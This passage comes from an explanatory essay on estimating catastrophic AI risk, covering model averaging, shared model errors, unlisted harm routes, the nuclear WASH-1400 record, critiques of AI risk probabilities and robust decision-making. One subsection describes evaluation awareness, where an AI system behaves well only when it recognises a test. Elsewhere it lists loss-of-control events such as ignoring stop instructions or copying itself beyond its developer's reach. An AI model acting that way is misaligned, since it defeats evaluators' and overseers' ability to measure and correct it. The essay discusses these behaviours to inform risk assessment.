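Neither structure supports the mixture's mean of 0.034. Like an average over safeguard policies, this mean is more useful to an insurer who has to set one price than to a regulator. If the regulator accepts a mean rate of at most 0.05, the average is within the limit even though one of the two structures exceeds it. It is more informative to tell the regulator that the average exceeds 0.05 only if the original formula has a weight above 80%, because people can then argue about whether the emergency response is that doubtful.

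The mixture can also look more reassuring than the original formula, because its upper end is 0.12 instead of 0.23, even though nobody has found any evidence against the original. On the other hand, the switch lets a sensitivity analysis include the model's structure. Here the switch accounts for 27% of the variance of ln(rate), more than N or a but less than p. If both cost the same, research money would therefore be better spent on finding out whether the response works than on counting groups.

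The weights could come from data. Bayesian model averaging starts with a weight for each structure and multiplies it by the probability that the structure gave to what actually happened:

new weight of structure i = wᵢ × P(data | i) / Σⱼ wⱼ × P(data | j)

Jackson and colleagues note that this method has produced well-calibrated probabilities and narrower intervals than the raw set of models in weather forecasting, where new outcomes arrive every day. For catastrophe models, there are almost no outcomes to update on, so the result depends mostly on the analyst's initial weights. A decade without a catastrophe has a probability of 78% under the original formula and 96% with the emergency response. If the two models start with equal weights, such a decade changes the weights only to 45% and 55%. Even a century without a catastrophe, with the same rate throughout, would leave the original formula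 with a weight of 34%.

More data wouldn't solve everything, because the weights always add up to 100%. If every structure on the list is wrong, the method still divides all the weight among them, and with enough data it usually gives nearly all of it to the least wrong one.

Averaging does have an advantage over choosing one structure. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) defines *model selection* as picking the most probable structure and then acting as if it were certain. Suppose the original formula has a weight of 40% and the structure with the emergency response has 60%. The safeguards from the value-of-information example would save $4.3 billion a year under the original formula, but only $0.4 billion with the emergency response. A regulator who selects the more probable structure would refuse to pay $1.5 billion a year for them. Averaged over both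 structures, they save about $2 billion a year, so they are worth buying.

When the weights are little more than guesses, it's better to show the models' results side by side, each with its own interval and the assumption that separates it from the others. The weighted mixture and its weights can go next to them for readers who need a single figure. A reader who disagrees with the weights can then recalculate the mean by hand.

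### Models that share their mistakes

All these methods use existing models, which are not a random sample of possible models. Modelers often read the same papers and rely on the same data. If their models share a mistake, it won't show up as a difference between them, so the differences will understate the real uncertainty.

The 2026 work on AI progress has this problem. A later update from the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate how capable AI must be to automate coding. One extrapolates the growth in AI companies' revenue, and the other, which the forecasters prefer, extrapolates how much AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at a factor of 2 and the level needed for full automation at a factor of 20. He estimated that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, so growing from 1 to 19 would take 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. This method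 depends much less on the shape of the growth curve than extrapolating task lengths does.

The forecasters combine the three methods in a weighted mixture, and each forecaster chooses the weights. The methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters took as a somewhat encouraging sign that their results were robust. But the same three people chose the inputs for every method, and all three methods feed into one simulation of computing power, staff and AI's help with research. The similar dates are therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three separate teams would have been. The forecasters tried not to look at the results before choosing the inputs, but they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

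The forecasters also adjust the combined result by hand. One of them thought the model's 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 were too confident, and reduced them to 60% and 80%. Lifland has long moved his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model that he can't identify. The 2025 version gave a median of December 2028, but he used 2030, which he later thought looked closer to the truth. An adjustment like this can allow for errors that all the methods share, which changing the methods' weights can't do.

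Climate science has many more models but faces the same difficulty. Research centres share computer code and simplify clouds and oceans in similar ways. In 2011, Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler estimated that 24 climate models contained only as much information as about eight independent ones. Models from different centres also shared similarities. Partly for this reason, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has less confidence in some ranges than the spread of the models would suggest.

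A simple formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra models. If n models have equally large errors and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. A correlation of only 0.09 reduces 24 models to about eight. With a correlation of 0.5, no number of models is worth more than two. The spread between the models then shows only half of the variance of their errors, because the shared half moves all of them in the same direction. Climate scientists can estimate such correlations by comparing each model with a century of temperature and rainfall records. AI risk modellers can't, so they don't know whether five models are worth four independent ones or barely more than one.

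Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop largely agreed that the field will need several models, partly because different decisions call for different models. A model that shows whether a risk is above a limit may be poor at comparing ways to reduce it. Jackson and colleagues also suggest that agreement between models on the ranking of risk-reduction measures may matter more than agreement on the level of risk. Two models could give very different figures for expected annual damage and still rank the measures in the same order. Someone with a fixed budget could then choose among the measures without knowing which figure is right.

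Agreement between models is good evidence for a ranking of measures when the models could have produced different rankings. The two models in the running example couldn't, because both multiply their inputs. With or without the emergency response, halving N cuts the rate by 50% and safeguards that lower p by 70% cut it by 70%. Suppose a third model adds 0.1 catastrophes per year that AI systems cause on their own initiative. A measure that prevents half of those would avoid 0.05 catastrophes per year, more than either of the other measures, but it would have no effect in the first two models. An analyst who wants to rely on a ranking should therefore include at least one model whose structure allows another measure to rank above the favoured one.

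A ranking also can't show whether a risk is acceptable. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models used to set or enforce limits may need conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates. In the running example, a regulator taking this approach would compare a limit of 0.05 with the original formula's mean of 0.061, not the average of 0.034, until someone shows that the emergency response works.

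## Unknowns that cannot be made inputs

Comparing models covers only the structures that someone has thought of and built. Other unknowns can't enter any model, however many the analyst compares. An unknown can be an input if it meets four conditions:

1. Someone can name it.
2. It has a definite value, even if nobody knows that value.
3. The model can run at every value it might have.
4. Someone can defend a distribution over those values.

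In the running example, the chance of success p meets all four conditions. A switch between two model structures also meets them if someone can argue for the weights. An unknown that fails any condition does not widen the interval, however important it is.

### Routes to harm that nobody has listed

The running example leaves out catastrophes without an attacker. Analysts know about this omission, so they can add a term for it and argue about the numbers, but they can't do this for a route to harm that nobody has thought of.

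Reactor engineers met this problem early. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) describes a 1953 proposal by the chief statistician at Hanford, where General Electric ran the US government's plutonium reactors. The statistician wanted to estimate the probability of a disaster by examining every small malfunction in the chain leading to it. Eight months later the company concluded that it couldn't get realistic figures, partly because its staff had trouble imagining all the ways a disaster could happen.

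AI systems have many uses in settings that their developers don't control, and Jackson and colleagues consider this a basic difference from nuclear and aerospace risk, where engineers can specify most failures in advance. They describe a more systematic search by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues. The assessor goes through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and possible actions, and the areas of life it could affect, rather than starting from well-known scenarios. The assessor then traces causes forwards from the system and backwards from each kind of harm. A search like this can identify previously unlisted routes to harm, but it can't show that none remain.

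### Terms without an agreed meaning

"Loss of control" has no single probability because the term can refer to different events. It could mean that an AI system ignores one instruction to stop, that it copies itself to computers its developer can't reach, or that humanity permanently loses power to AI systems. An expert thinking of the ignored instruction might put the chance at 90%, while one thinking of the permanent loss might say 2%, and both could be right. Their average of 46% isn't an estimate of either event's probability, and anyone who fitted a distribution to both answers would be mistaking a difference in definition for uncertainty about the world.

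Fixing a definition solves this problem but can make the question less useful. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, discusses a question on the forecasting website Metaculus about whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. More than 1,300 forecasters gave a combined probability of 96%. The fine print defines the match by scores on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the 96% on that definition, but think the definition is too weak for the answer to matter to policy.

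The analyst can instead estimate the probability of each of several narrower events, such as an AI system running for a week on computers its developer can't shut down. Each event has a definite probability. Whoever uses the estimates can then decide which events should count as loss of control, just as they decide how much damage counts as a catastrophe.

### People who adapt

Suppose attackers can choose between two methods, one with a 0.001 chance of success per attempt and the other with a 0.0008 chance, and they all use the better one, so p is 0.001. If a safeguard blocks that method completely, p falls by only 20% if the attackers switch to the other method, and to zero if they don't. The formula accepts any value of p but doesn't specify how p changes when defences change, so it can't account for attackers switching methods.

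An analyst can add a rule for whether attackers switch methods after the safeguard. If they never switch, p is 0 after the safeguard, and if they always use the best remaining method, it is 0.0008. Running the model under both rules gives a range without an exact prediction of the attackers' behaviour. The range still depends on the model's list of two methods, and attackers may invent a third.

Jackson and colleagues note that most current AI risk models are snapshots of a likely attack against an assumed defence. Real attackers and defenders respond to each other within a single attack, over hours or weeks, and also change their practices from month to month. A model can include these responses, but each one adds parameters that somebody has to estimate. Modellers can instead keep the model simple and revise it whenever something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable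 AI system. Workshop participants doubted that the field has enough people and money to keep up.

Publishing an estimate can also change what people do. Suppose a regulator will require safeguards if the published mean rate is above 0.05 catastrophes per year, and the safeguards would prevent 70% of catastrophes. In the running example, they would lower the mean from 0.061 to 0.018. Publishing any figure above 0.05 would therefore make the mean 0.018, and publishing any other figure would leave it at 0.061, so the analyst cannot publish a correct mean even by anticipating the regulator's response.

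The solution is to publish both figures, 0.061 without the safeguards and 0.018 with them, which treats the policy as a choice. This requires a clear description of the world without the policy, which is harder to give for AI than for most risks. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay contrasts AI with asteroids, where the risk without human action is well defined. AI risk without human action is zero, because nobody would build the AI. "Progress without safety work" isn't a clear baseline either, since companies try to make their systems controllable as an ordinary part of building a product.

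### Tests that an AI system may recognise

Participants in the 2026 workshop also worried about evaluation awareness, where an AI system may recognise a test and behave differently than in real use. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 tests and sees no dangerous action. If the system behaves the same way in real use, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the chance of a dangerous action per task is below 0.3%. Now suppose the system always behaves well when it recognises a test, and that it recognised 90% of the 1,000 tests. Only the other 100 are informative, and the limit rises to 3%. If it recognised all of them, the tests set no limit.

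The share of tests that the system recognises as tests is well defined, and the calculation works for any value of it. But a distribution for that share is hard to defend, because much of the evidence comes from more tests of the same system. An analyst can reduce the problem by using tests built from real tasks, or monitored records of real use. Otherwise, reporting the result at several assumed shares, including 100%, is safer than picking one distribution.

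The same concern applies to experts simulated by a language model, as in SaferAI's cyber study. Jackson and colleagues warn that such estimates are circular because the model producing them is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. They add that as systems become more capable and better able to recognize when they are being evaluated, their answers may become more biased.

### Adding a term for everything else

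One reply to all this is that the analyst can cover whatever is missing with an extra term:

rate = N × a × p + U

Here U is the rate of catastrophes from everything the formula omits. U can be loosely named, and the formula can be computed for any value of it, so the reply depends on whether anyone can defend a distribution for U. The mean of the total rate depends heavily on that distribution. If U is lognormal with a median of 0.01 per year and a 90% interval from 0.001 to 0.1, the mean rises from 0.061 to 0.088. With the same median and an interval from 0.0001 to 1, it rises to 0.56.

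Years without a catastrophe are the most direct evidence, because they count against every route to catastrophe, including those the model doesn't list. But ten such years only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.3 per year if it has been constant, or below about 1.5 per year in the latest year if it has been doubling annually.

A rule from the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If 200 serious AI incidents include ten kinds that have each happened once, the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 5%. The rule is useful for judging how complete a list of incidents is, but it assumes that the process producing them stays the same, and it doesn't show how many of the new kinds could be catastrophic.

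An analyst could also look at how often accidents in other industries had causes that experts had not listed. This evidence doesn't come from AI, so the analyst would have to argue that the comparison is fair. Finally, the analyst could ask experts for a range, but they would have nothing to examine when answering, and even their ranges for familiar quantities tend to be too narrow.

A term like U is also a poor fit for some of the unknowns described above. It doesn't define "loss of control", and it can't represent attackers who adapt, because their response also changes N, a and p. U is more useful for working backwards from a decision. If a regulator accepts a mean rate of at most 0.1, the formula's 0.061 leaves at most 0.039 for the mean of U, or about one catastrophe every 26 years. Anyone who wants to rely on the estimate would then have to argue that catastrophes from all the omitted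 routes together are no more frequent than that.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

A mistake in the model's reasoning or code can't be an input either. A modeller who could name the mistake would correct it, and a model can't run at the value "this model is wrong". The chance of a serious mistake has to be added from outside. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, do this with a standard rule of probability:

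P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A risk model gives only P(X | A), the probability that the catastrophe happens (X) if the model's own argument is sound (A).

Suppose a model gives a risk of one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that its argument is flawed, and the risk is one in a thousand if so, then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

or about 11 in a million. Some 90% of the risk now comes from the possibility of a flaw, and halving the model's own figure would make almost no difference.

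In the running example, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year, averaged over the distribution of rates, is 4.4%. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and a 20% risk of catastrophe if there is one. Then

P(X) = 0.044 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 ≈ 0.06

or 6%. The correction matters much less here because the original estimate was already high. It can also lower an estimate. If the risk given a flaw is only 1%, the result is 4.1%.

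The risk of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is the hardest number to defend. Ord and colleagues say we have very little idea what it should be in their example, a possible disaster at a particle collider. An analyst can avoid choosing a single value by using the full range from 0% to 100%.

| Model's own estimate | Chance of a flaw | Result for the chosen risk if flawed | Result for any risk if flawed |
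|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 11 in a million | 1 in a million to 1% |
| 4.4% | 10% | 6% | 4% to 14% |

The range for the very low estimate covers a factor of 10,000, compared with 3.5 for the running example. A very low estimate of catastrophic risk therefore needs much more support than a moderate one. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives the extreme case of a physicist who worked on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider and spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the collider would create a black hole that destroys the Earth. Nobody can be that sure of an argument, so the figure provides almost no information about the actual risk.

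### How often arguments are flawed

Ord and colleagues look for evidence on how often arguments fail. One study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff make dosing errors about 1% to 2% of the times they give a drug, even though lives are at stake. Audits have found errors in nearly 90% of spreadsheets in real use, though many of those errors are trivial. As a rough guide, a risk model with ten steps and a 1% chance of a serious mistake in each has about a 10% chance of containing at least one.

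They also divide flaws into three types: an inadequate theory, an inadequate model based on the theory, and a wrong calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant physics but left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth is 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because the theory was inadequate, since nobody then knew that radioactivity heats the planet. AI risk models can have all three types of flaw, and they have no established theory as reliable as those in physics.

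A flaw in an argument doesn't mean that its conclusion is wrong. Physicists estimated that an American collider had less than a two-in-a-billion chance per year of producing matter that would consume the Earth. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the reasoning. They pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be alive to observe the alternative. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

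The formula also applies to Ord and colleagues' own argument. Suppose a report estimates a risk at one in a billion, and their method would raise that to one in a million. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take the report's estimate at face value, the combined estimate is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

Using several arguments can reduce the chance that all of them fail. The main safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider gives three arguments that black holes made there would not destroy the Earth. First, the black holes should evaporate. Second, if they don't, they should be unable to lose their electric charge, and any dangerous charged black holes made by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth and destroyed it. Third, if they could lose their charge, any that could consume the Earth quickly would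 also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 1%. Combining AI risk models rarely reduces the chance of error that much, because their builders share data and ideas.

An analyst who uses this formula with the discrepancy factor D has to avoid counting the same error twice. D covers errors whose size someone has estimated, so a "flaw" should mean a mistake so serious that N × a × p × D carries no information about the real rate.

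### The nuclear record

Nuclear power is the best example of how such estimates have fared, because its analysts published a figure for a very rare event and reactors then kept running. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission began the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400). Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led a team of more than 50 people, who worked on it for three years. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports that Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the commission, asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

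The final report, published in 1975, predicted one core-damage accident per 20,000 years of reactor operation, according to *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, a post on an online forum. The team put the uncertainty at a factor of 5, which implies a range from one per 4,000 to one per 100,000 reactor-years.

In 1978 a committee chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the NRC (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). The committee couldn't tell whether the estimate was too high or too low, but it was certain that the error bounds were too narrow and, in general, "greatly understated". It thought a factor of 5 was too small but had no time to work out a better one. Its reasons included a lack of data, poor statistics and the difficulty of estimating how often one cause disables several parts at once.

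The clearest example of poor statistics involves control rods, which engineers insert to stop the nuclear reaction. The study's team needed the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. That chance would be one in a trillion if rods failed independently, and one in a million if all three failed in 1% of the cases where one did. The team took the geometric mean of the two, one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues called the lower figure absurd, since a shared cause is obviously possible. They pointed out that assuming a normal distribution instead of a lognormal one would have given roughly one in a million. The team had averaged only two models, and Lewis and colleagues also noted that such averaging is valid only if the set of models is exhaustive.

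They accepted that no list of accident sequences can be mathematically complete. Analysts need to be able to show with reasonable assurance that they have left out only small contributions to the risk. In the three years since publication, nobody had found a new sequence that doubled or tripled the total risk. Some members concluded that unlisted sequences would multiply it by a small factor at most. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that the risk was far below the limit set by experience.

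Hardly anyone defended the original interval, but the industry's analysts disagreed with the committee about the direction and size of the errors. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and at worst less than 4 times too low, and that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. By contrast, *WASH-1400* (1981), an article in the journal *Nuclear Technology*, reports that the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, thought the bounds were perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly" so.

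The NRC accepted the committee's findings. In January 1979 its chairman told Congress in a policy statement (Hendrie, 1979) that the commission no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. Staff could still use the method to compare accident sequences or designs where they had enough data.

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* puts American commercial experience at that point at about 400 reactor-years. At one accident per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of one by then was 2%, and at the upper end of the study's range it was about 10%. The paper found the accident consistent with the study's estimate for a release of that kind, but a single event is consistent with a wide range of rates.

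Later experience gives more to compare.

| | Reactor-years per core-damage accident |
|---|---|
| Study's central estimate | 20,000 |
| Study's range | 4,000 to 100,000 |
| US experience when Three Mile Island happened | 400 |
| US experience since passing 4,000 reactor-years | More than 4,000 |
| World experience to the 2011 Fukushima disaster, counting three accidents | About 4,800 |
| The same, counting each of the five reactors that melted | About 2,900 |

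Stopping the count on the day of an accident makes the rate look as high as possible. With one accident in 4,000 reactor-years, the same Bayesian calculation as for the computer worms gives a 90% interval from one per 1,000 to one per 23,000. That includes the study's central estimate, so American experience alone can't show that the estimate was wrong. World experience suggests that the estimate was 4 to 7 times too low, which is within the study's factor of 5 if Fukushima counts as one accident but not if it counts as three. World experience is also an imperfect test, because it includes Chernobyl, whose Soviet design was unlike anything in the study. Rasmussen's team had examined only two reactors in detail and extended the results to about 100.

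The study was better at ranking accidents than at estimating their total rate. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) notes that the study had identified small leaks of cooling water and operator error as major contributors to meltdown risk, and both occurred at Three Mile Island. Six months before that accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC wasn't giving these problems enough attention. The accident revived interest in the method, and by 1982 the NRC was using it to set priorities for inspection and research.

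Completeness remained a problem in later work. In 1990, the NRC published core-damage frequencies for a new set of plants, each as a 90% range, but its main chart covered only accidents that begin inside the plant. Earthquakes and other external events appeared in a separate section, so a reader who looked only at the chart would have seen reasonable intervals for only part of the risk.

### Whether AI estimates are lower bounds

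A scenario-based AI risk model can cover only a few of the possible scenarios. Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods may therefore produce lower-bound estimates of risk. They consider such estimates useful for finding the main routes to harm and comparing ways to reduce it, but less suited to showing that a system is safe. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, which has well-developed lists of attack methods. Loss of control has no comparable list and no history from which to draw one.

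An omitted route can only add to the total, but the estimate still isn't necessarily a lower bound, because the risk from the included routes may be overestimated. If the experts put p ten times too high, N × a × p could exceed the real rate even with several routes missing. Lewis and colleagues found errors in both directions in the nuclear study, including a failure to allow for operators' ability to improvise during an accident, which made the risk look too high. An AI estimate is a lower bound only if any overestimate of the listed scenarios is no larger than the risk from the missing ones, and nobody can check that directly.

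### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic and think none works here. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the risk from large asteroids using physics and the record of small impacts, but no such theory exists for technology and politics. The remaining way is personal judgement, but people's judgements vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of extinction risk by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, and the middle half of superforecasters' estimates ran from almost zero to 1%.

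A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives a forecast below 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the second forecaster is worse. Someone who exaggerates rare risks a thousandfold could therefore have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI forecasts are too high, partly because people who fear AI are more likely to study the subject.

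Their main point is about legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may do has to explain why, and "experts feel that the risk is 3%" isn't an explanation that a reasonable person must accept. They don't object to publishing forecasts, and they accept forecasts of nearer, better-defined events.

*Big Bang, Low Bar*, a 2023 paper that compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, gives the main reply. The engineers who warned against launching *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to draw on. The paper argues that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities taken from experts' qualitative judgements. They can't avoid this when a choice has to be made, because doing nothing is also a choice. A regulator who declines to use any number still acts as if the risk were below some unstated level.

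Jackson and colleagues add that a model can help people make decisions without predicting the future perfectly. Building one forces the people building it to state their assumptions, shows where evidence is missing and identifies the steps where a defence would do most good. Lewis and colleagues defended subjective probabilities for individual steps if they come from people with relevant experience. They compared these probabilities to racetrack odds, which match race results closely over time. But they warned that such judgements could be badly wrong where nobody has any experience, and nobody has experienced the last steps of an AI catastrophe.

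Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would do more harm than good. Another of the essay's readers objected that it is hard to be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. The same reader asked whether such policies should also have to work if the risk is high.

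The objection is much stronger against some estimates than others. Historical data exist for the number of ransomware attacks each year and the share that succeed, but not for the chance that an AI system would permanently take power. An expert can't make up for the missing data by giving a wide range. An estimate built mostly from inputs without such data is weak grounds for a costly restriction by itself, but it can still show which assumptions would make the restriction worthwhile.

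### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Robust decision-making takes that idea further. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the research organisation RAND set it out in 2003, and water agencies in the western United States have used it to plan for an uncertain climate. The analyst runs the model for each policy under consideration in many possible futures, often thousands, without first assigning probabilities to the futures. For each future, the analyst calculates a policy's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best policy for that future. The analyst then finds the conditions in which a promising policy fails and changes the policy so that it fails less badly.

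Suppose a regulator can choose between strict and basic safeguards. The strict safeguards, from the value-of-information example, cost $7 billion a year and prevent 70% of catastrophes that would each cost $100 billion. The basic ones cost $0.3 billion a year and prevent 40%. The table gives each policy's regret in billions of dollars a year.

| True rate without safeguards, per year | No safeguards | Basic | Strict |
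|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 0 | 0.3 | 7.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0 | 6.4 |
| 0.23 | 9.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 63 | 23 | 0 |

The first three rates are the ends and the median of the 90% interval. At every rate in that interval, basic safeguards are at most $0.3 billion a year worse than the best policy. People who disagree about the risk by a factor of 500 could therefore agree on basic safeguards. This is the method's main appeal for AI, where people may never agree on probabilities.

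Basic safeguards do badly if the true rate is 1 per year, which is possible if the formula has missed an important route. The analyst can respond with a plan that starts with basic safeguards and moves to strict ones when agreed warning signs appear, such as several attacks in one year that nearly succeeded. This works only if the signs appear early enough and the strict safeguards can start quickly.

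The method removes the need to defend a distribution, but someone still has to name the futures, and the model still has to run in each of them. The choice of futures also has some of the influence that probabilities would have had. A planner minimizing worst-case regret would choose basic safeguards if the highest rate in the table were 0.23, and strict ones if the table included a rate of 1. Whoever sets the table's highest rate has to judge which rates are worth taking seriously, and critics can dispute that judgement just as they could dispute a distribution.

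## Reporting the interval

An interval is of little use to readers who don't know what it describes. An analyst should therefore publish it with the definition and period of the output, the interval's level, the kind of uncertainty it covers, the unknowns it includes and the conditions it assumes.

Reporting an interval without its level can mislead readers. In the running example, the 90% interval runs from 0.0004 to 0.23 catastrophes per year, and its ends differ by a factor of about 530. The 50% interval from the same distribution runs from 0.0028 to 0.036, a factor of only 13. A reader who mistook the 50% interval for a 90% interval would think the analyst knew far more about the rate than they did.

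Flood engineers in the United States adopted similar rules after Hurricane Katrina, when official inquiries found that engineers needed to treat uncertainty more explicitly. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Principles of Risk Analysis for Water Resources* (2017) tells analysts to give a range of values with their likelihoods where possible. Analysts must also explain how uncertainty affects the results and how much confidence they have in the figures they give decision-makers.

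### A model report

A report on the running example could read as follows. The dates and the damage threshold are invented, like the inputs.

> This estimate covers attacks by human groups using AI that each cause at least $100 billion of damage, from 2027 to 2036. The median rate is 0.01 attacks per year, with a 90% interval of 0.0004 to 0.23. The interval describes uncertainty about the average rate over the decade, not variation from year to year. The rate has an 11% chance of exceeding 0.1 per year. After averaging over this uncertainty, the chance of at least one such attack in a given year is 4.4%. The estimate assumes that attackers have AI systems as capable as those of December 2026 and that safeguards stay the same. It multiplies the number of capable groups, their attempts per year and the chance that an attempt succeeds. Experts judged all three, and the calculation treats them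 as independent. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would be 0.0001 to 0.78. The interval does not account for attackers learning from failure, defenders responding, catastrophes without a human attacker, routes to harm that nobody has listed, or mistakes in the reasoning or code. If the formula could be wrong by a factor of 10 in either direction, the interval would be 0.0002 to 0.49.

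The report gives the annual probability separately because readers can't work it out from the median. If the rate were known to be the median, 0.01 per year, the chance of an attack in a given year would be about 1%. Averaged over the uncertainty in the rate, the chance is 4.4%, because the rate could be much higher than the median. This average is lower than the mean rate of 0.061 because a very high rate means several attacks in one year, while the probability of at least one can't exceed 100%.

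The alternative intervals, which allow for correlated inputs and for an imperfect formula, matter as much as the main one. Without them, a reader would know that the analyst assumed independence but not whether that assumption changed the interval much.

### Whether an interval around a probability means anything

Some people think the 4.4% figure is all a decision-maker needs. In the debate over the essay-contest entry on AI risk, one commenter argued that probabilities of probabilities reduce to a single number. On this view, someone who gives a 40% chance that a politician's probability of re-election is 70%, and a 60% chance that it is 45%, should bet as if it were 55%.

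Another commenter noted that the same probability can be split in many ways. A 10% risk could be an even chance of 1% or 19%, or a 10% chance of 99.1% and a 90% chance of 0.1%. Both splits could describe the same event, depending on which facts one imagines learning first. An interval around a probability is therefore meaningless until the analyst says what someone would have to learn to move from the average to one end.

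In the running example, those facts are the values of N, a and p. An analyst who learned all three would have a 90% chance of arriving at an annual probability between 0.04% and 21%. Someone who could also read the attackers' messages might arrive at a probability close to 0% or 100%.

The entrant used a story about a house to defend reporting the spread. The owner believes the house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then explains that houses wired by one bad electrician have a 50% chance and all others have a 1% chance. The owner should find out who did the wiring, if possible, because a safer house needs almost no precautions and a dangerous one needs rewiring at once. If every house had the same 10% risk, the owner would learn nothing about the risk by checking who did the wiring.

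The two positions fit different decisions. The average is enough for an insurer who has to set a price today and can't investigate further. A regulator who could commission research, or revise a rule later, also needs to know how far new evidence could move the estimate.

*Expressing and communicating uncertainty in relation to quantitative risk analysis* makes a different objection. It describes how analysts in the offshore oil and gas industry usually treat a probability as a true but unknown value and put uncertainty around their estimate of it. The paper argues that this makes results hard to explain and easily weakens the conclusions when the uncertainty is large. The model report avoids some of the confusion by putting its interval around a rate and giving the annual probability as a single figure. The interval still weakens the conclusion, which is appropriate for one this wide.

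Others hold that some evidence supports only a range, with no distribution inside it. *Embedding some benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty* notes that benefit-cost analysts generally assume that a single joint probability distribution can describe what they don't know. Aven and Zio (2011), in *Some considerations on the treatment of uncertainties in risk assessment*, cover alternatives such as interval probability, which gives a lower and an upper limit for a probability. An analyst who takes this approach should call the results bounds. For example, the p-box for p puts the mean rate between 0.0023 and 0.23 per year. This range looks much like a 90% interval, but nobody has assigned a probability to the mean falling in any particular part of it.

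### Which average to report

The same debate also covered whether to average probabilities by taking their simple mean or the geometric mean of their odds. The answer depends on whether the probabilities describe different ways the world might be or different people's opinions.

One commenter illustrated the first case with two coins. One coin is fair. The other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with each rate equally likely. A player wins if both coins land heads, so the chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. The simple mean of these is 25%, and the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 9%.

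When the numbers describe possible worlds, only the simple mean gives the right betting odds. Suppose a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20. Someone who plays many times, with a new biased coin for each game, will win about a quarter of the games and gain $5 per game on average. Someone who believed the 9% figure would expect to lose $11 per game and refuse to play.

The distribution of rates in the running example also describes possible worlds, so the simple mean of 4.4% is the right annual probability. The geometric mean of odds would give about 1%.

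Pooling forecasts is different, because each forecaster has already averaged over the worlds they consider possible. Suppose three people give odds of 1 to 10, 1 to 100 and 1 to 1,000. The geometric mean of their odds is 1 to 100, or about 1%, while the simple mean of their probabilities is 3.4%. The researcher Jaime Sevilla recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default for pooling forecasts. It did better than the simple mean and the median in two large comparisons using past forecasts. It also responds consistently to new evidence. If everyone's odds double, the pooled odds double too.

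Sevilla recommends the simple mean for combining models whose assumptions can't all be true. Some disagreements about AI are similar. Aida and Bjorn, the two imaginary forecasters whose estimates average 47% or 0.4% depending on the method, may hold incompatible views of how AI works. The better summary is 47% if one of them is roughly right and nobody knows which, but there is a case for 0.4% if both are making noisy guesses from the same evidence. Past forecasts can't show which method is better for catastrophes, because scoring them requires questions with known answers.

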